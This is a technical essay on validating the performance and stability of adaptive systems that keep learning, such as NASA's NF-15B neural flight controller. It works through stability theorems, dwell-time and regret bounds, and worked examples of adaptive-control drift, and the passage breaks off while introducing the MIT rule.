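# Validating the performance and stability of adaptive systems that keep learning over long periods

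## What does it mean to validate a system that keeps learning?

An adaptive system uses feedback from its operation to change its own behaviour while it runs. Examples include flight controllers that retune themselves after damage and medical software that retrains itself on data from new patients. Most software is locked, meaning that its behaviour stays fixed until someone approves an update. Validating a system means showing that it will do its job where people use it. Engineers can test a locked system in the same form that users will run, but they can test an adaptive system only as it exists on the day of the test. It then goes through a sequence of later versions or internal states, called its trajectory, which nobody has seen yet.

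### What the tests of a learning flight controller covered

NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center flew an adaptive controller on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes how the team prepared the controller. It was meant to keep an aircraft flyable after a failure such as a jammed tail surface. A reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond, turns the pilot's stick movements into target motions, and a conventional controller acts to reduce any deviation from them. Neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, learn patterns in the error and add a further correction.

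The weights change during flight at a rate equal to an adaptation gain, G, times the sum of two terms. One term depends on the current error, and the other pulls the weights back so that they cannot grow without limit. A larger G means faster learning. A proof guarantees that both the tracking error and the weights stay bounded.

Before flight, the team tested the software against a written list of requirements, and a test conductor and a witness marked each result as a pass or a fail. The team compared the networks in simulation with the same networks on the flight hardware, ran them with and without simulated failures, and checked the simulated loads on the airframe. Pilots flew the simulator to judge the handling and the jolt when the networks switched off. The team chose the failures from a menu, which let them lock a stabilator (the movable tailplane) at a set angle or alter the response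 of the canards (the small wings ahead of the main ones).

Some of the most useful findings concerned the safety monitor that switched the networks off. The worst case the team considered was a network suddenly commanding a large, sustained deflection of a control surface. In simulation, the original monitor disengaged the networks at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped. The team added a second device, a "floating limiter", which held the excursion to about 2.3 g.

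None of the listed tests covered what the weights would be after a hundred hours of learning, or how the networks would respond to a failure that wasn't among those chosen for testing. This was reasonable for a research aircraft because the networks could act only within a set range of flight conditions, and the conventional control laws took over outside it. Flight safety therefore depended largely on the limits and the fallback, and much less on predicting what the networks would learn. An operator who wanted to leave the learning switched on for years would need that prediction.

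Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues studied another network from the same NASA programme in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (V&V stands for verification and validation). Their simulated failure runs lasted about ten seconds each, with the failure halfway through, which left about five seconds for the network to learn after the damage. They thought it practically impossible to analyse in advance every way such a system could become unsafe or unstable, and they proposed two monitors to watch the network in flight. One flags data unlike those of normal flight, and the other flags learning that fails to settle.

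### Verification, validation, performance and stability

Verification compares a system's measured properties with its written specification. Validation checks whether the system will perform its intended task in its real surroundings. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a report from a US research centre for systems engineering, treats validation as an argument made up of claims about the future, premises that support them, and warrants, which explain why the premises bear on the claims. On the NF-15B, comparing the simulation with the flight hardware was verification, while establishing whether a pilot with a jammed tail surface could get the aircraft home is validation. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, holds that the general definitions stay the same when part of the system is AI. That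 seems right, and it also means that someone validating an adaptive system still has to supply the warrant.

Performance is how well the system does its task on a stated measure, such as tracking error or the share of correct diagnoses. For an adaptive system, the measure also needs a specified time period, because accuracy on release day can differ a lot from the average over the following year, and even more from accuracy in the worst week of that year.

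Stability means that the system's state stays bounded and returns towards the intended behaviour after a disturbance. Liu and colleagues use exact definitions from control engineering that go back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. To show stability, engineers look for a function V(x), similar to stored energy, that is zero at the intended state, x = 0, and positive everywhere else in the surrounding region. If V never increases as the system moves, the system is stable, and paths that start near the intended state stay near it. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at x = 0, the system is asymptotically stable, and nearby paths also converge on the intended state. The NF-15B proof established boundedness, which is weaker than convergence because a tracking error can stay bounded at a size that no pilot would accept.

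Two other properties are often called stability. One is retention, which means keeping earlier abilities while learning new ones. Researchers in continual learning, the field that studies networks that learn one task after another, often call this "stability" and contrast it with plasticity, the ability to keep learning. A Lyapunov proof does not guarantee retention, because a network can lose its ability to recognise last year's cases while every weight stays within bounds.

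A retraining loop settles in a different sense, when each round of retraining returns nearly the same model as the round before. The model may influence its own training data. A fraud filter, for example, gets outcome data only for the payments it lets through. A loop with this kind of feedback can settle on a poor model, so a lack of further change doesn't show that the model is good.

### What changes after release, and when

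A system can change most obviously through its parameters, the numbers inside the model, such as the weights on the NF-15B. It can also change through stored memory. A program that saves past cases and looks them up later may give different answers even if its parameters stay the same, and so may an AI agent that keeps notes on earlier tasks. The software around the model can change too, including its limits, thresholds, instructions and connections to other programs. The NF-15B team could alter gains and limits through configuration files without recompiling the flight program, and Larson and colleagues report that the team corrected some faults this way at the end of testing. People made those changes, but a program can also change the software around it by itself. Someone who checks only the parameters will miss changes to the memory and the surrounding software.

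The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a study of these questions, which NASA and the manufacturer Honeywell carried out. The report, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), is not FAA policy, but it contains one of the clearer accounts of the problem. It defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through an active feedback process to achieve a goal while the system or its environment changes.

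Wilkinson and colleagues' definition of an adaptive system requires "active feedback". This excludes the many aircraft controllers that switch between settings according to speed or altitude, because they take those settings from a table that engineers worked out beforehand and never revise it in the light of their own results. The definition does include a neural network that learned only during development, even though such a network is locked before anyone flies with it. Their example is a fuel gauge in which a network turns sensor readings into a fuel level. The developers trained the network and locked it, then checked its error against independent data and showed by analysis that its output could not go badly wrong between the test points. For certification, such a network is much like any other locked component, provided that someone also shows that its learning mechanism is off.

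Validation also depends on when the system changes. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system fully adaptive if it changes continuously in operation and partially adaptive if it changes only periodically. A diagnostic tool that retrains every three months produces distinct versions, and its maker can test each one before release. If every version needs separate approval before use, the tool is in effect a locked system with frequent updates. A controller whose weights change throughout a flight leaves no pause for such testing. Some designs combine the two approaches. The example controller that Honeywell analysed calculates new parameter values during operation but applies them only when triggered, such as by a pilot's command or a detected failure.

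Testing can still be useful when a system changes continuously. In *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues study programs that build and update their models throughout execution. They see tests as a way for domain experts to find which uses suit such a program and which do not. However, each scenario covers only a finite stretch of experience that someone chose in advance.

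### The premise behind certification

Conventional safety assurance in aviation assumes that correct behaviour can be "specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation", in the words of Wilkinson and colleagues. The assumption holds for the fuel gauge but fails in several ways for a controller that learns in flight. The controller's parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many settings, and testers cannot try them all. Testers also have trouble saying what the right output would be, because the controller's internal state depends on what it has learned and cannot be observed. They can predict its performance only if they know its learning history.

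They propose relying more on mathematical analysis and simulation and less on tests. Software testers can group inputs into a manageable number of classes and measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but the team concedes that in 2016 it knew of no equivalent methods for the space of states a system might reach through learning. Their proposal was therefore partly a call for research, and the report recommends a trial of the whole method on a real adaptive system.

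They raise two main concerns about adaptive control. The adaptation must always be stable, with safe behaviour during the transition, and it must be fast enough relative to everything else going on, such as the pilot's reactions. In many designs these demands conflict. A high adaptation gain makes the controller learn quickly but can produce violent transients and poor stability. A low gain reduces these problems, but an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing then flies for longer on settings meant for an intact one. The NF-15B team faced the same conflict. Their networks had to learn quickly enough to help the pilot of a damaged aircraft, without causing transients as they learned that would get in the pilot's way.

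### From one version to a trajectory

A release test supports a claim about one version of the system, but users rely on the system's whole trajectory, from release to the end of the horizon (the length of operation the claim is meant to cover). The claim about one version does not entail the claim about the trajectory, so validation needs a further premise to link the two.

In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argued that traditional methods of testing and proof cannot certify online adaptive systems, because those methods rest on assumptions that do not hold for such systems. They offered a framework for reasoning about these systems, with preliminary results on neural networks. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* cites earlier formal work by Mili's group as evidence that, in certain families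 of networks, the data encountered during learning significantly affect behaviour.

A companion paper spells out the assumptions. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, write every verification result in the form

P(S ≥ R | A) = p

Here S is the system, R is the specification, ≥ means that S satisfies R, A is the assumption behind the method, and p is the probability of the result. For a test, A is the assumption that the test environment is at least as demanding as the operating environment. This is a strong assumption even for ordinary software. A successful test establishes only that the program is correct on the cases tested. Any broader conclusion depends on those cases being representative, which Sheldon and Mili call "usually a doubtful proposition".

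Their notation also shows the gap. Let S₀ be the version at release and Sₜ the version at time t. The test estimates P(S₀ ≥ R | A). Users need the probability that Sₜ ≥ R at every t up to the horizon T, which the first number does not determine. Suppose a system passes through a hundred versions and each one, independently, has a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting the specification. The chance that all of them meet it is then about 90 per cent. Real versions are not independent, since each grows out of the last. Dependence can raise the figure to as much as 99.9 per cent, if either all the versions meet the specification or none do. It can hardly lower the figure, because a hundred risks of 0.1 per cent add up to 10 per cent at most. The larger doubt is whether later versions have a 99.9 per cent chance at all, since a test at release supports that figure only for the version at release.

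The linking premise might be that the system cannot move far from the tested version before the horizon, that it cannot leave a region in which every version is acceptable, or that each new version will be tested separately before anyone relies on it. Four unknowns make the premise hard to support in any form.

One is the adaptation rate, the speed at which the system changes. The designer of the NF-15B controller could set the gain G, which determines how strongly the weights respond to an error, but the errors depend on the flight. Two aircraft with the same G but different errors would drift from the tested version at different speeds.

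The direction of change is just as uncertain. The system learns whatever the feedback rewards, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a controller may adapt to sensor noise instead of the aircraft's real dynamics. It may also drift away from a good solution during quiet stretches of flight, when the signals carry little useful information. They suggest a dead band, which blocks learning until the inputs carry enough information to learn from. Limiting the speed of change gives little assurance by itself, because a small drift in a bad direction can do more harm than a large change in a good one.

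The environment both supplies the learning data and sets the standard for correct behaviour. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists it as one of several sources of uncertainty. The goals may change because customers or regulators want something new, and operators may not behave as the system's designers assumed. The list also includes "model drift", in which the system adapts and the engineers' model of it goes out of date, so they are reasoning about a system that no longer exists.

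The maker can choose the horizon, but many products have no stated end date. Evidence from ten seconds of simulated flight, or from a year of hospital records, is not enough to support an open-ended promise. Weyns and colleagues propose replacing the single release test with a process that produces evidence for as long as the system runs. They would require a new assurance argument to be ready before the system begins any operation that the old one did not cover. To meet that deadline, the people in charge need to know roughly how fast the system is changing.

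## How does a guarantee depend on the rate of change?

When a system carries its state over from one version to the next, it can be unstable even if each version would be stable when frozen and run unchanged. Whether the system is stable depends on how fast the versions follow one another. Engineers know how to check a frozen version, but requiring every version to pass that check is too weak to link the tested version of such a system to the later ones.

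### Stable versions, unstable system

The worked example below uses an invented system that does not model any real product. *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems* (Vrabel, 2019) presents a standard counterexample for a single speed of change, and the worked example adapts it by making that speed adjustable.

Let x hold two deviations from the intended behaviour, say the errors in an aircraft's pitch and roll, so that x = 0 is ideal. The deviations follow the equation x' = A(t)x, where x' is the rate of change of x and the matrix A(t) stands for the version running at time t:

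A(t) = −I + J + βv(t)v(t)ᵀ, with J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] and v(t) = (cos ωt, −sin ωt)

The term −I shrinks every deviation at rate 1. The term J rotates the deviation clockwise by one radian per unit of time without changing its size. The last term pushes the deviation outwards along the direction v with strength β, and v rotates clockwise at ω radians per unit of time. Nothing else in A(t) changes, so ω is the system's adaptation rate.

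When v is frozen, the matrix is constant, and its eigenvalues give the rates at which solutions grow or decay. If they all have negative real parts, every deviation dies out. Here the eigenvalues are ½(β − 2 ± √(β² − 4)), whichever way v points. At β = 1.5 their real part is −0.25, so deviations eventually shrink like e^(−0.25t) in every frozen version. But if v turns with ω = 1, the exact solution Vrabel gives has a part that grows as e^((β−1)t). At β = 1.5 this is e^(0.5t), so that part becomes about 23 times larger with each full turn of v.

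A deviation along v grows at a rate of 0.5, because the outward push of 1.5 exceeds the shrinkage of 1. In a frozen version, v stays fixed, and J soon turns the deviation into directions where it shrinks. When ω = 1, v turns exactly as fast as J turns the deviation, so a deviation that starts along v stays there and keeps growing.

To find the speeds at which this happens, use coordinates that turn with v. Write x = R(t)z, where R(t) is the rotation that takes the first axis to v(t). Since R' = ωJR, and J commutes with rotations, the equation becomes z' = Bz with

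B = [[β − 1, 1 − ω], [ω − 1, −1]]

B does not depend on time, so its eigenvalues determine whether the system is stable. A constant two-by-two system is stable when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. The trace is β − 2, which is negative for β below 2. The determinant is (1 − ω)² − (β − 1), so for β below 2 the system is stable when (1 − ω)² > β − 1. At β = 1.5, the system is unstable for ω between about 0.29 and 1.71, and stable outside that range.

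Both slower and faster change are therefore safe. When ω is above 1.71, v rotates so quickly that only its average push affects the deviation, and that average is 0.75 in every direction, which is less than the shrinkage. A tester who tried ω = 0.1 and ω = 3 would see deviations die out both times and might wrongly conclude that the speeds in between were safe. The direction of change also matters. If v turned anticlockwise, ω would be negative, (1 − ω)² would exceed 1, and the system would be stable at any speed.

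Engineers meet the same gap in gain scheduling, the switching between precomputed settings that many aircraft controllers use. In *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans (1991) call the method successful in many applications but warn that, without further analysis, such designs have no guarantee even of basic stability. The gap does not affect every adaptive product. A diagnostic tool that reads each scan afresh carries no deviation over from one version to the next, so the question is how well each version performs, which the second half of this section covers.

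### How slow is slow enough?

Slow-variation theorems repair the frozen-version argument by limiting how fast the system can change. Suppose that the size of the matrix, ‖A(t)‖, never exceeds M, and that every eigenvalue of every frozen version has a real part below −α. Then all deviations decay exponentially as long as ‖A'(t)‖ stays below a certain positive limit. Vrabel credits the best-known of these theorems to Desoer, Coppel and Rosenbrock. Desoer (1970), in *Slowly varying discrete system xi+1=Aixi*, proved the counterpart for systems that change in discrete steps, such as those updated periodically. *Sufficient conditions for stability of linear time-varying systems* (1987) derives explicit formulas that depend only on M and α.

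The proof that Kahane (1992), in *On the stability of solutions of linear differential systems*, gives makes it clear why speed matters. For each moment t, take the matrix P(t) that solves PA + AᵀP = −I, and use xᵀP(t)x as a measure of stored energy. Its rate of change is −|x|² + xᵀP'(t)x. The first part is the decay that the frozen version would produce. The second part arises because the measure itself shifts as the system changes, and it can be positive. Kahane bounds it in terms of ‖A'‖ and obtains

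|x(t)|² ≤ C · exp(−t/a + c∫₀ᵗ‖A'(s)‖ds) · |x(0)|²

where C, a and c are constants that depend only on M and the eigenvalue margin. Elapsed time pushes the exponent down and accumulated change pushes it up. The deviation dies out if the rate of change is always small enough, if the total change over all time is finite, or if the average rate of change tends to zero. Under the average condition a burst of rapid change is allowed, and the deviation may grow during the burst.

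These theorems promise much less speed than the worked example can actually stand. For a system with n numbers in its state, Vrabel restates the limit as

‖A'(t)‖ < [2/(2n − 1)] · α^(4n−2) / (2M^(4n−4))

With n = 2, α = 0.25 and M = 1.78, the right-hand side is about 0.0000081. In the example, ‖A'(t)‖ equals βω, or 1.5ω, so the formula permits ω up to about 0.0000054, roughly 1/54,000 of the true threshold of 0.29. Vrabel's paper gives ‖A'(t)‖ as 0.5 at β = 1.5 and ω = 1, but differentiating the matrix gives 1.5. Both values exceed the limit. The paper also gives an alternative condition, α > 4M, which no matrix can meet because an eigenvalue is never larger than the matrix's norm. Given these two errors, 54,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

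Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, prove a much sharper result. They describe the frozen versions by two numbers, K and λ, such that a deviation in any frozen version is never more than Ke^(−λt) times its starting size. K allows for temporary growth before the decay takes hold. If L is the fastest rate at which A changes, the system is stable whenever

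K · L · log(min{2, K}) < λ²

In the example, K is √7 (about 2.65), λ is 0.25 and L is 1.5ω. The condition permits ω up to about 0.023, a thirteenth of the threshold. Someone who knows A(t) exactly can get a higher limit by calculating Kahane's energy measure for this system. When v lies along the first axis, P = [[5, 3], [3, 3.5]]. Because P turns with v, the unwanted second part of the energy's rate of change is at most 6.18ω|x|². This stays below the decay term, |x|², for ω up to 0.16.

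| Method | What it requires | Largest ω it permits | Shortfall against the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating coordinates | A(t) and its exact path | 0.29 | none |
| Energy measure built as in Kahane | A(t) and a limit on its turning speed | 0.16 | 1.8 times |
| Condition of Hill and Ilchmann | K, λ and L | 0.023 | 13 times |
| Formula restated by Vrabel | M, α and a limit on ‖A'‖ | 0.0000054 | 54,000 times |

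The less an engineer knows about a system's later versions, the more slowly the system must change for the theorem to cover it. Nobody can write down a learning system's later versions at release, so coarse bounds such as M and α may be all the engineer has. A learning rate 54,000 times below what the system could tolerate would often make the learning pointless. Exceeding one of these limits doesn't show that a system is unstable, only that this proof doesn't cover it.

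Hill and Ilchmann also prove a bound for a limited time, which holds even when the change is too fast for their stability condition. After time t, the deviation is at most K·exp((KLt/4 − λ)t) times its starting size. Up to t = 4λ/(KL), the exponent is zero or negative, so the deviation cannot exceed K times its starting size. In the example, this period lasts 5 units of time at ω = 0.05, and halving the speed doubles it to 10. Such a bound may be enough for a single flight or a short mission.

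Some systems pass through settings that would make them unstable if those settings stayed fixed. Mazenc and Malisoff (2018), in *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, give a stability theorem that covers such systems, including nonlinear ones. The theorem requires the energy to decay on average over every window of a certain length, although it may grow at some settings. The system is then stable if its settings change more slowly than the average decay rate divided by twice the sensitivity of the energy measure to the settings. In one of their examples, a system with a single state variable passes through unstable settings for about 7 per cent of each cycle. The same energy measure works for all its settings, so the sensitivity is zero and the system is stable however fast the settings change.

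Averaging has limits, though. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) proves that a system has unbounded solutions if it changes slowly enough, every frozen version of it has a growing part, and no eigenvalue comes close to the border between growth and decay.

### When versions change in jumps

Many systems change abruptly, as when a controller switches to another set of gains or a manufacturer installs a retrained model overnight. The rate of change is not finite at such a jump, so a limit on ‖A'‖ cannot apply. The guarantee then depends on how long the system runs on each version before it changes again, which control engineers call the dwell time.

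Suppose, in another invented example, that a system updates its two deviations in steps and has two versions, with the matrices

F = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and G = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Versions F and G are each stable alone, and in the long run each step roughly halves the deviations. But the first step after a switch can more than double them. If the system alternates between F and G at every step, the worst deviation grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. If it keeps each version for four steps, the deviation still grows, but by only 0.8 per cent per cycle. If it keeps each version for at least five steps, every stay reduces the deviation to at most 63 per cent of its starting size, and the system is stable whatever the order of the switches.

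A fixed minimum stay is inconvenient, because sometimes a system has good reason to switch twice in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that an average is enough. Their condition is that the number of switches in any interval of length t is at most N₀ + t/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ is an allowance for bursts. Suppose each version has its own energy measure, which decays at rate λ while that version runs. At a switch, the new version's measure may read up to μ times higher than the old one. After time t the energy is then at most

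μ^N₀ · exp((ln μ/τ − λ)t)

times its starting value, and it dies out if τ exceeds ln μ/λ. If μ is 10 and λ is 0.05 per day, updates must be at least 46 days apart on average. The formula also puts a price on bursts. With an allowance of three extra switches, the energy may rise a thousandfold before it falls, and the system is still, by definition, stable.

A system's designers may not know μ or λ. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) gives a stability result that doesn't require these values, for a controller that learns in periods called epochs. The target behaviour stays constant within an epoch and jumps at the end of it. The result requires the jumps to be bounded, all the targets to share a common decay bound, and each epoch to last at least a fixed multiple of its place in the sequence. The hundredth epoch must therefore last at least a hundred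 times as long as the shortest permitted first epoch. Because the epochs keep lengthening, they eventually exceed whatever dwell time the system needs, even if nobody has calculated it. The drawback is that the controller revises its target less and less often, but this suits the paper's setting, where the aircraft or machine under control has fixed, though unknown, dynamics.

*Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation* (Sung, Patil and Safonov, 2020) covers both jumps and gradual drift with one condition, which limits the average difference between successive versions of the system over a window of N steps. Earlier theorems limited the largest single difference, which ruled out any big jump. Limiting the average allows a big jump if little else changes around it. The theorem even allows versions that are briefly destabilising, as can happen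 when a switching controller tries a poor setting. For the same average rate, however, the condition becomes harder to meet as the window lengthens, so a long period of little change cannot make up for a short burst of rapid change.

The speed of change needs no limit if every version shrinks every deviation from the first step, with deviations measured the same way for all versions. Hill and Ilchmann's result for stepwise systems includes this case as the condition log K < λ. Versions F and G fail this condition because each lets a deviation grow before shrinking it. A maker who can design the versions freely is often better off preventing this temporary growth than limiting the speed of change.

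### Keeping up with a changing environment

A system must adapt fast enough to keep up with changes in its environment, but adapting too fast may make it unstable. The minimum rate needed to keep up may be higher than the maximum rate at which the system is stable.

The theory of online learning measures how far behind a system falls. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several options and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. A fraud filter choosing among several rules for flagging payments is one example. Static regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single option, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a much stronger rival, which makes the best choice in every round:

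Dynamic regret = Σ loss of the learner's choice in round t − Σ smallest available loss in round t

Static and dynamic regret can differ greatly. Suppose a learner chooses between two options over a million rounds. The first has no loss for the first 500,000 rounds and a loss of 1 in every later round, and the second has a loss of 1 for the first 500,000 rounds and none after that. A learner that always picks the first option loses 500,000 in total. Its static regret is zero because the other fixed choice would have lost just as much, but its dynamic regret is 500,000 because switching halfway would have avoided every loss. A bound on static regret therefore may not show whether an adaptive system follows changes, which is its purpose.

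No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the environment changes arbitrarily, so guarantees assume a limit on the total change. This limit, the variation budget V, applies to the sum over the horizon of the largest change in any option's expected loss from one round to the next. A budget of 1 allows one option's expected loss to rise from 0 to 1 in a single round, or losses to drift by one millionth per round for a million rounds. The budget resembles the accumulated change in Kahane's exponent, except that Kahane's integral measures change in the system rather than in its environment.

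Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, showed that, for a fixed number of options, the best achievable dynamic regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3) in the hardest environment within the variation budget V. Many other environments allow lower regret. Their method divides the horizon of T rounds into blocks of D rounds and restarts an ordinary learning algorithm at the beginning of each block, discarding everything it learned before. Searching for the best single option adds regret of about √D per block, or about T/√D across all T/D blocks. The best option may also change within a block, which adds at most about DV over the whole horizon. Longer blocks reduce the first source of regret and increase the second. The two are equal at D = (T/V)^(2/3), where each is V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

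For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the figures are as follows.

| Variation budget V | Best block length | Dynamic regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 rounds | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 rounds | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The average regret per round equals (V/T)^(1/3), so it depends only on how fast the environment changes. Halving it would require the environment to change one-eighth as fast. Running the system for longer does not reduce the average if change continues at the same pace. In an environment that never changes, regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 in total here, and the average per round keeps falling as the horizon grows.

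### An unknown variation budget

The designers need to know V to choose the restarting method's block length, and a wrong guess can greatly weaken the guarantee. If they assume V = 1 and use blocks of 10,000 rounds when V is really 1,000, the bound on the second kind of loss is 10 million. The learner cannot lose more than 1 million in a million rounds, so the guarantee is worthless. If they use blocks of 100 rounds when V = 1, the bound is about 100,000, ten times what it could have been, because the learner keeps discarding experience that is still useful.

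*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) presents a method that learns how much past data to use. Its basic algorithm uses only the data in a sliding window of recent rounds. A second algorithm tries different window lengths in successive blocks of rounds and favours those that have earned more reward. Searching for a good window adds regret of order T^(3/4), even when the environment hardly changes. For a million rounds that is about 32,000, against 10,000 for a learner told at the start that V is 1.

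Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed this extra regret, apart from logarithmic factors. Their method runs copies of a base algorithm over time spans of many different lengths. If the copies' results differ in a way that would be very unlikely in a constant environment, the method flags a change and restarts. Its regret is of the order of V^(1/3)T^(2/3) or √(ST), whichever is smaller, where S is the number of stretches during which nothing changes. A single abrupt change in a million rounds, which is easier to detect than gradual drift, gives S = 2 and a regret of about 1,400, compared with 10,000 for the same total change spread out as drift.

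Both methods still assume that losses lie within a known range and that the learner sees the result of each choice before the next round. A hospital, however, may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. The methods also assume that the environment does not change in response to the learner's choices, which is doubtful for a fraud filter whose opponents study it. The most important limitation is that the regret bound still contains V, even though the algorithm can run without knowing it. An operator who wants a numerical guarantee at release therefore has to bound the environment's future change from other knowledge, because past data cannot establish how much the world will change next year.

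### A good average and a disastrous week

Dynamic regret adds up losses over the whole horizon, so it barely limits when they occur. Suppose the million rounds are spread evenly over a year, or about 19,200 a week. With V = 1, the bound of 10,000 is an average loss of 1 per cent. A learner that chose perfectly for 51 weeks could fail completely in more than half the rounds of the remaining week and still meet it. With V = 1,000, the bound allows five consecutive weeks of total failure.

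This matters in practice because losses tend to cluster just after a change. Consider a restarting learner with blocks of 10,000 rounds. If its favourite option becomes useless halfway through a block, the learner has 5,000 rounds of good experience with that option to unlearn, and it may go on choosing it for thousands of rounds. At 19,200 rounds a week, that could mean a day or two of almost constant failure without exceeding the bound. The bound also applies to expected regret, which is an average over many hypothetical runs, while an operator gets only one run. The yearly average may be what matters for a system that recommends films, but a performance claim for one that adjusts insulin doses has to include a limit on the loss in each week or hour, which the variation budget for the year cannot provide.

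## What do the stability proofs of adaptive control guarantee?

An engineer who designs a self-tuning controller usually wants a limit that holds at every moment, whereas a regret bound only limits total loss over a horizon. Adaptive control, the branch of engineering that studies such controllers, has proofs of these moment-by-moment limits over an unlimited horizon. But the proofs assume a lot about the machine, and the effects of breaking an assumption can take days to appear.

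### A proof for one deviation and one gain

Suppose a machine has a single deviation x from its intended state, which follows

x' = ax + u

Here u is the controller's correction, and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, the deviation grows when nothing corrects it. The controller applies u = −kx and adjusts its own gain k by the rule

k' = γx²

The constant γ is the adaptation gain. Under this rule k can rise but never fall.

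Since stable frozen versions do not guarantee a stable system, the proof treats x and k together. Pick any number k* greater than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

The terms containing k cancel, which is why the rule for k uses x². V is a Lyapunov function that never increases, so x and k both stay bounded. Since k never falls, it must converge to some value. The integral of x² over all time equals the total rise in k divided by γ, so it is finite. Because the rate of change of x is also bounded, x converges to zero. The designer does not need to know k*, which appears only in the proof, and the same controller works for every a and every starting deviation.

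However, the controller need not learn what a is. Solving the equations gives the final gain k∞ in terms of the starting values k₀ and x₀:

(k∞ − a)² = (k₀ − a)² + γx₀²

Two identical machines can end up with different controller gains if they start from different deviations. With a = 1, γ = 1 and k₀ = 0, the gain settles at 2.4 after a starting deviation of 1 and at 4.2 after a starting deviation of 3.

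The proof relies on all of these assumptions:

- The equation is complete, with no hidden dynamics and no delay before the correction acts.
- The constant a never changes.
- Nothing outside the system pushes x.
- The sensor measures x exactly.
- The designer knows which way u pushes x. If the sign were wrong, a rising gain would amplify the deviation.
- The actuator can deliver whatever correction the controller asks for, however large or sudden.
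- The controller updates k continuously and can raise it as far as necessary.

Stability proofs for larger systems require more assumptions. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the usual design, in which the controller makes the machine follow a reference model. If the controller can measure the machine's whole state, the designer must know that some fixed controller setting would make the machine match the model perfectly, and must know the sign of the control effect. If the controller can measure only an output, the standard proofs also require the designer to know the order of the machine's equations and how directly the input acts on the output. They also require that internal motions the output does not reveal die out by themselves.

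The cancellation in V' also requires the unknown parameters to enter the equations linearly. In a neural network with several layers, only the last layer's weights do. Many proofs for networks therefore let the controller adjust only the last layer. Annaswamy and Fradkov know of very few results in which the hidden layers adapt as well.

### A small constant disturbance

The next example breaks two of the assumptions. It is an illustration and does not model any product. Set a = 0 and add a constant disturbance d, such as a slight bias in an actuator, so that x' = u + d. Once the gain has started to rise, the correction nearly balances the disturbance, and x is about d/k. Substituting this into the rule for k gives k' = γd²/k², and therefore

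k³ ≈ 3γd²t

The gain k grows as the cube root of time, without limit. This would do no harm if the equation were complete, because a higher gain makes the deviation smaller. But suppose each correction takes effect 0.1 seconds late, and the designer left this delay out of the equation. For a fixed gain and a delay τ, the loop is stable only if kτ is less than π/2, so here k must stay below about 15.7. With γ = 1, d = 0.1 and a small starting gain, the system develops as follows.

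| Time in operation | Gain k | Deviation x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.8 | 0.021 |
| 10 hours | 10.3 | 0.0097 |
| 24 hours | 13.7 | 0.0073 |
| 36 hours | 15.7 | 0.0064, then growing oscillations |

At about 36 hours the loop becomes unstable. The deviation oscillates more and more widely, which makes the gain k rise faster. Because k cannot fall, the loop never recovers.

With the disturbance, V' becomes −k*x² + dx, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d/k*. The proof still limits large deviations, but it no longer rules out a rise in V while x is small. The system spends nearly all its time there, and changes in the gain account for the rise in V.

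A 24-hour test that recorded only performance would give entirely reassuring results, because the deviation shrinks throughout. The time to failure is the cube of the critical gain divided by 3γd². Halving the disturbance extends it to about 144 hours, and halving the delay extends it to about 12 days, so a cleaner test environment can hide the fault for longer. Testers who also recorded k would see it climbing. If they suspected drift, they could raise the disturbance to 1 to make the system fail in 22 minutes, but only someone who already had this mechanism in mind would think of that test.

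The usual safety margins do not help much either. *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) points out that gain and phase margins, the standard measures of how much error a linear controller can tolerate, do not apply to adaptive controllers. An engineer could stop the example system from adapting after an hour and find that it tolerates a delay of 0.33 seconds, more than three times the actual delay. That result is correct for the frozen version, but if the system keeps running, its margin will fall to zero in another day and a half.

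### Drift and bursting

Instability troubled adaptive control before anyone had a proof. In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule,

θ' = −γe · ∂e/∂θ

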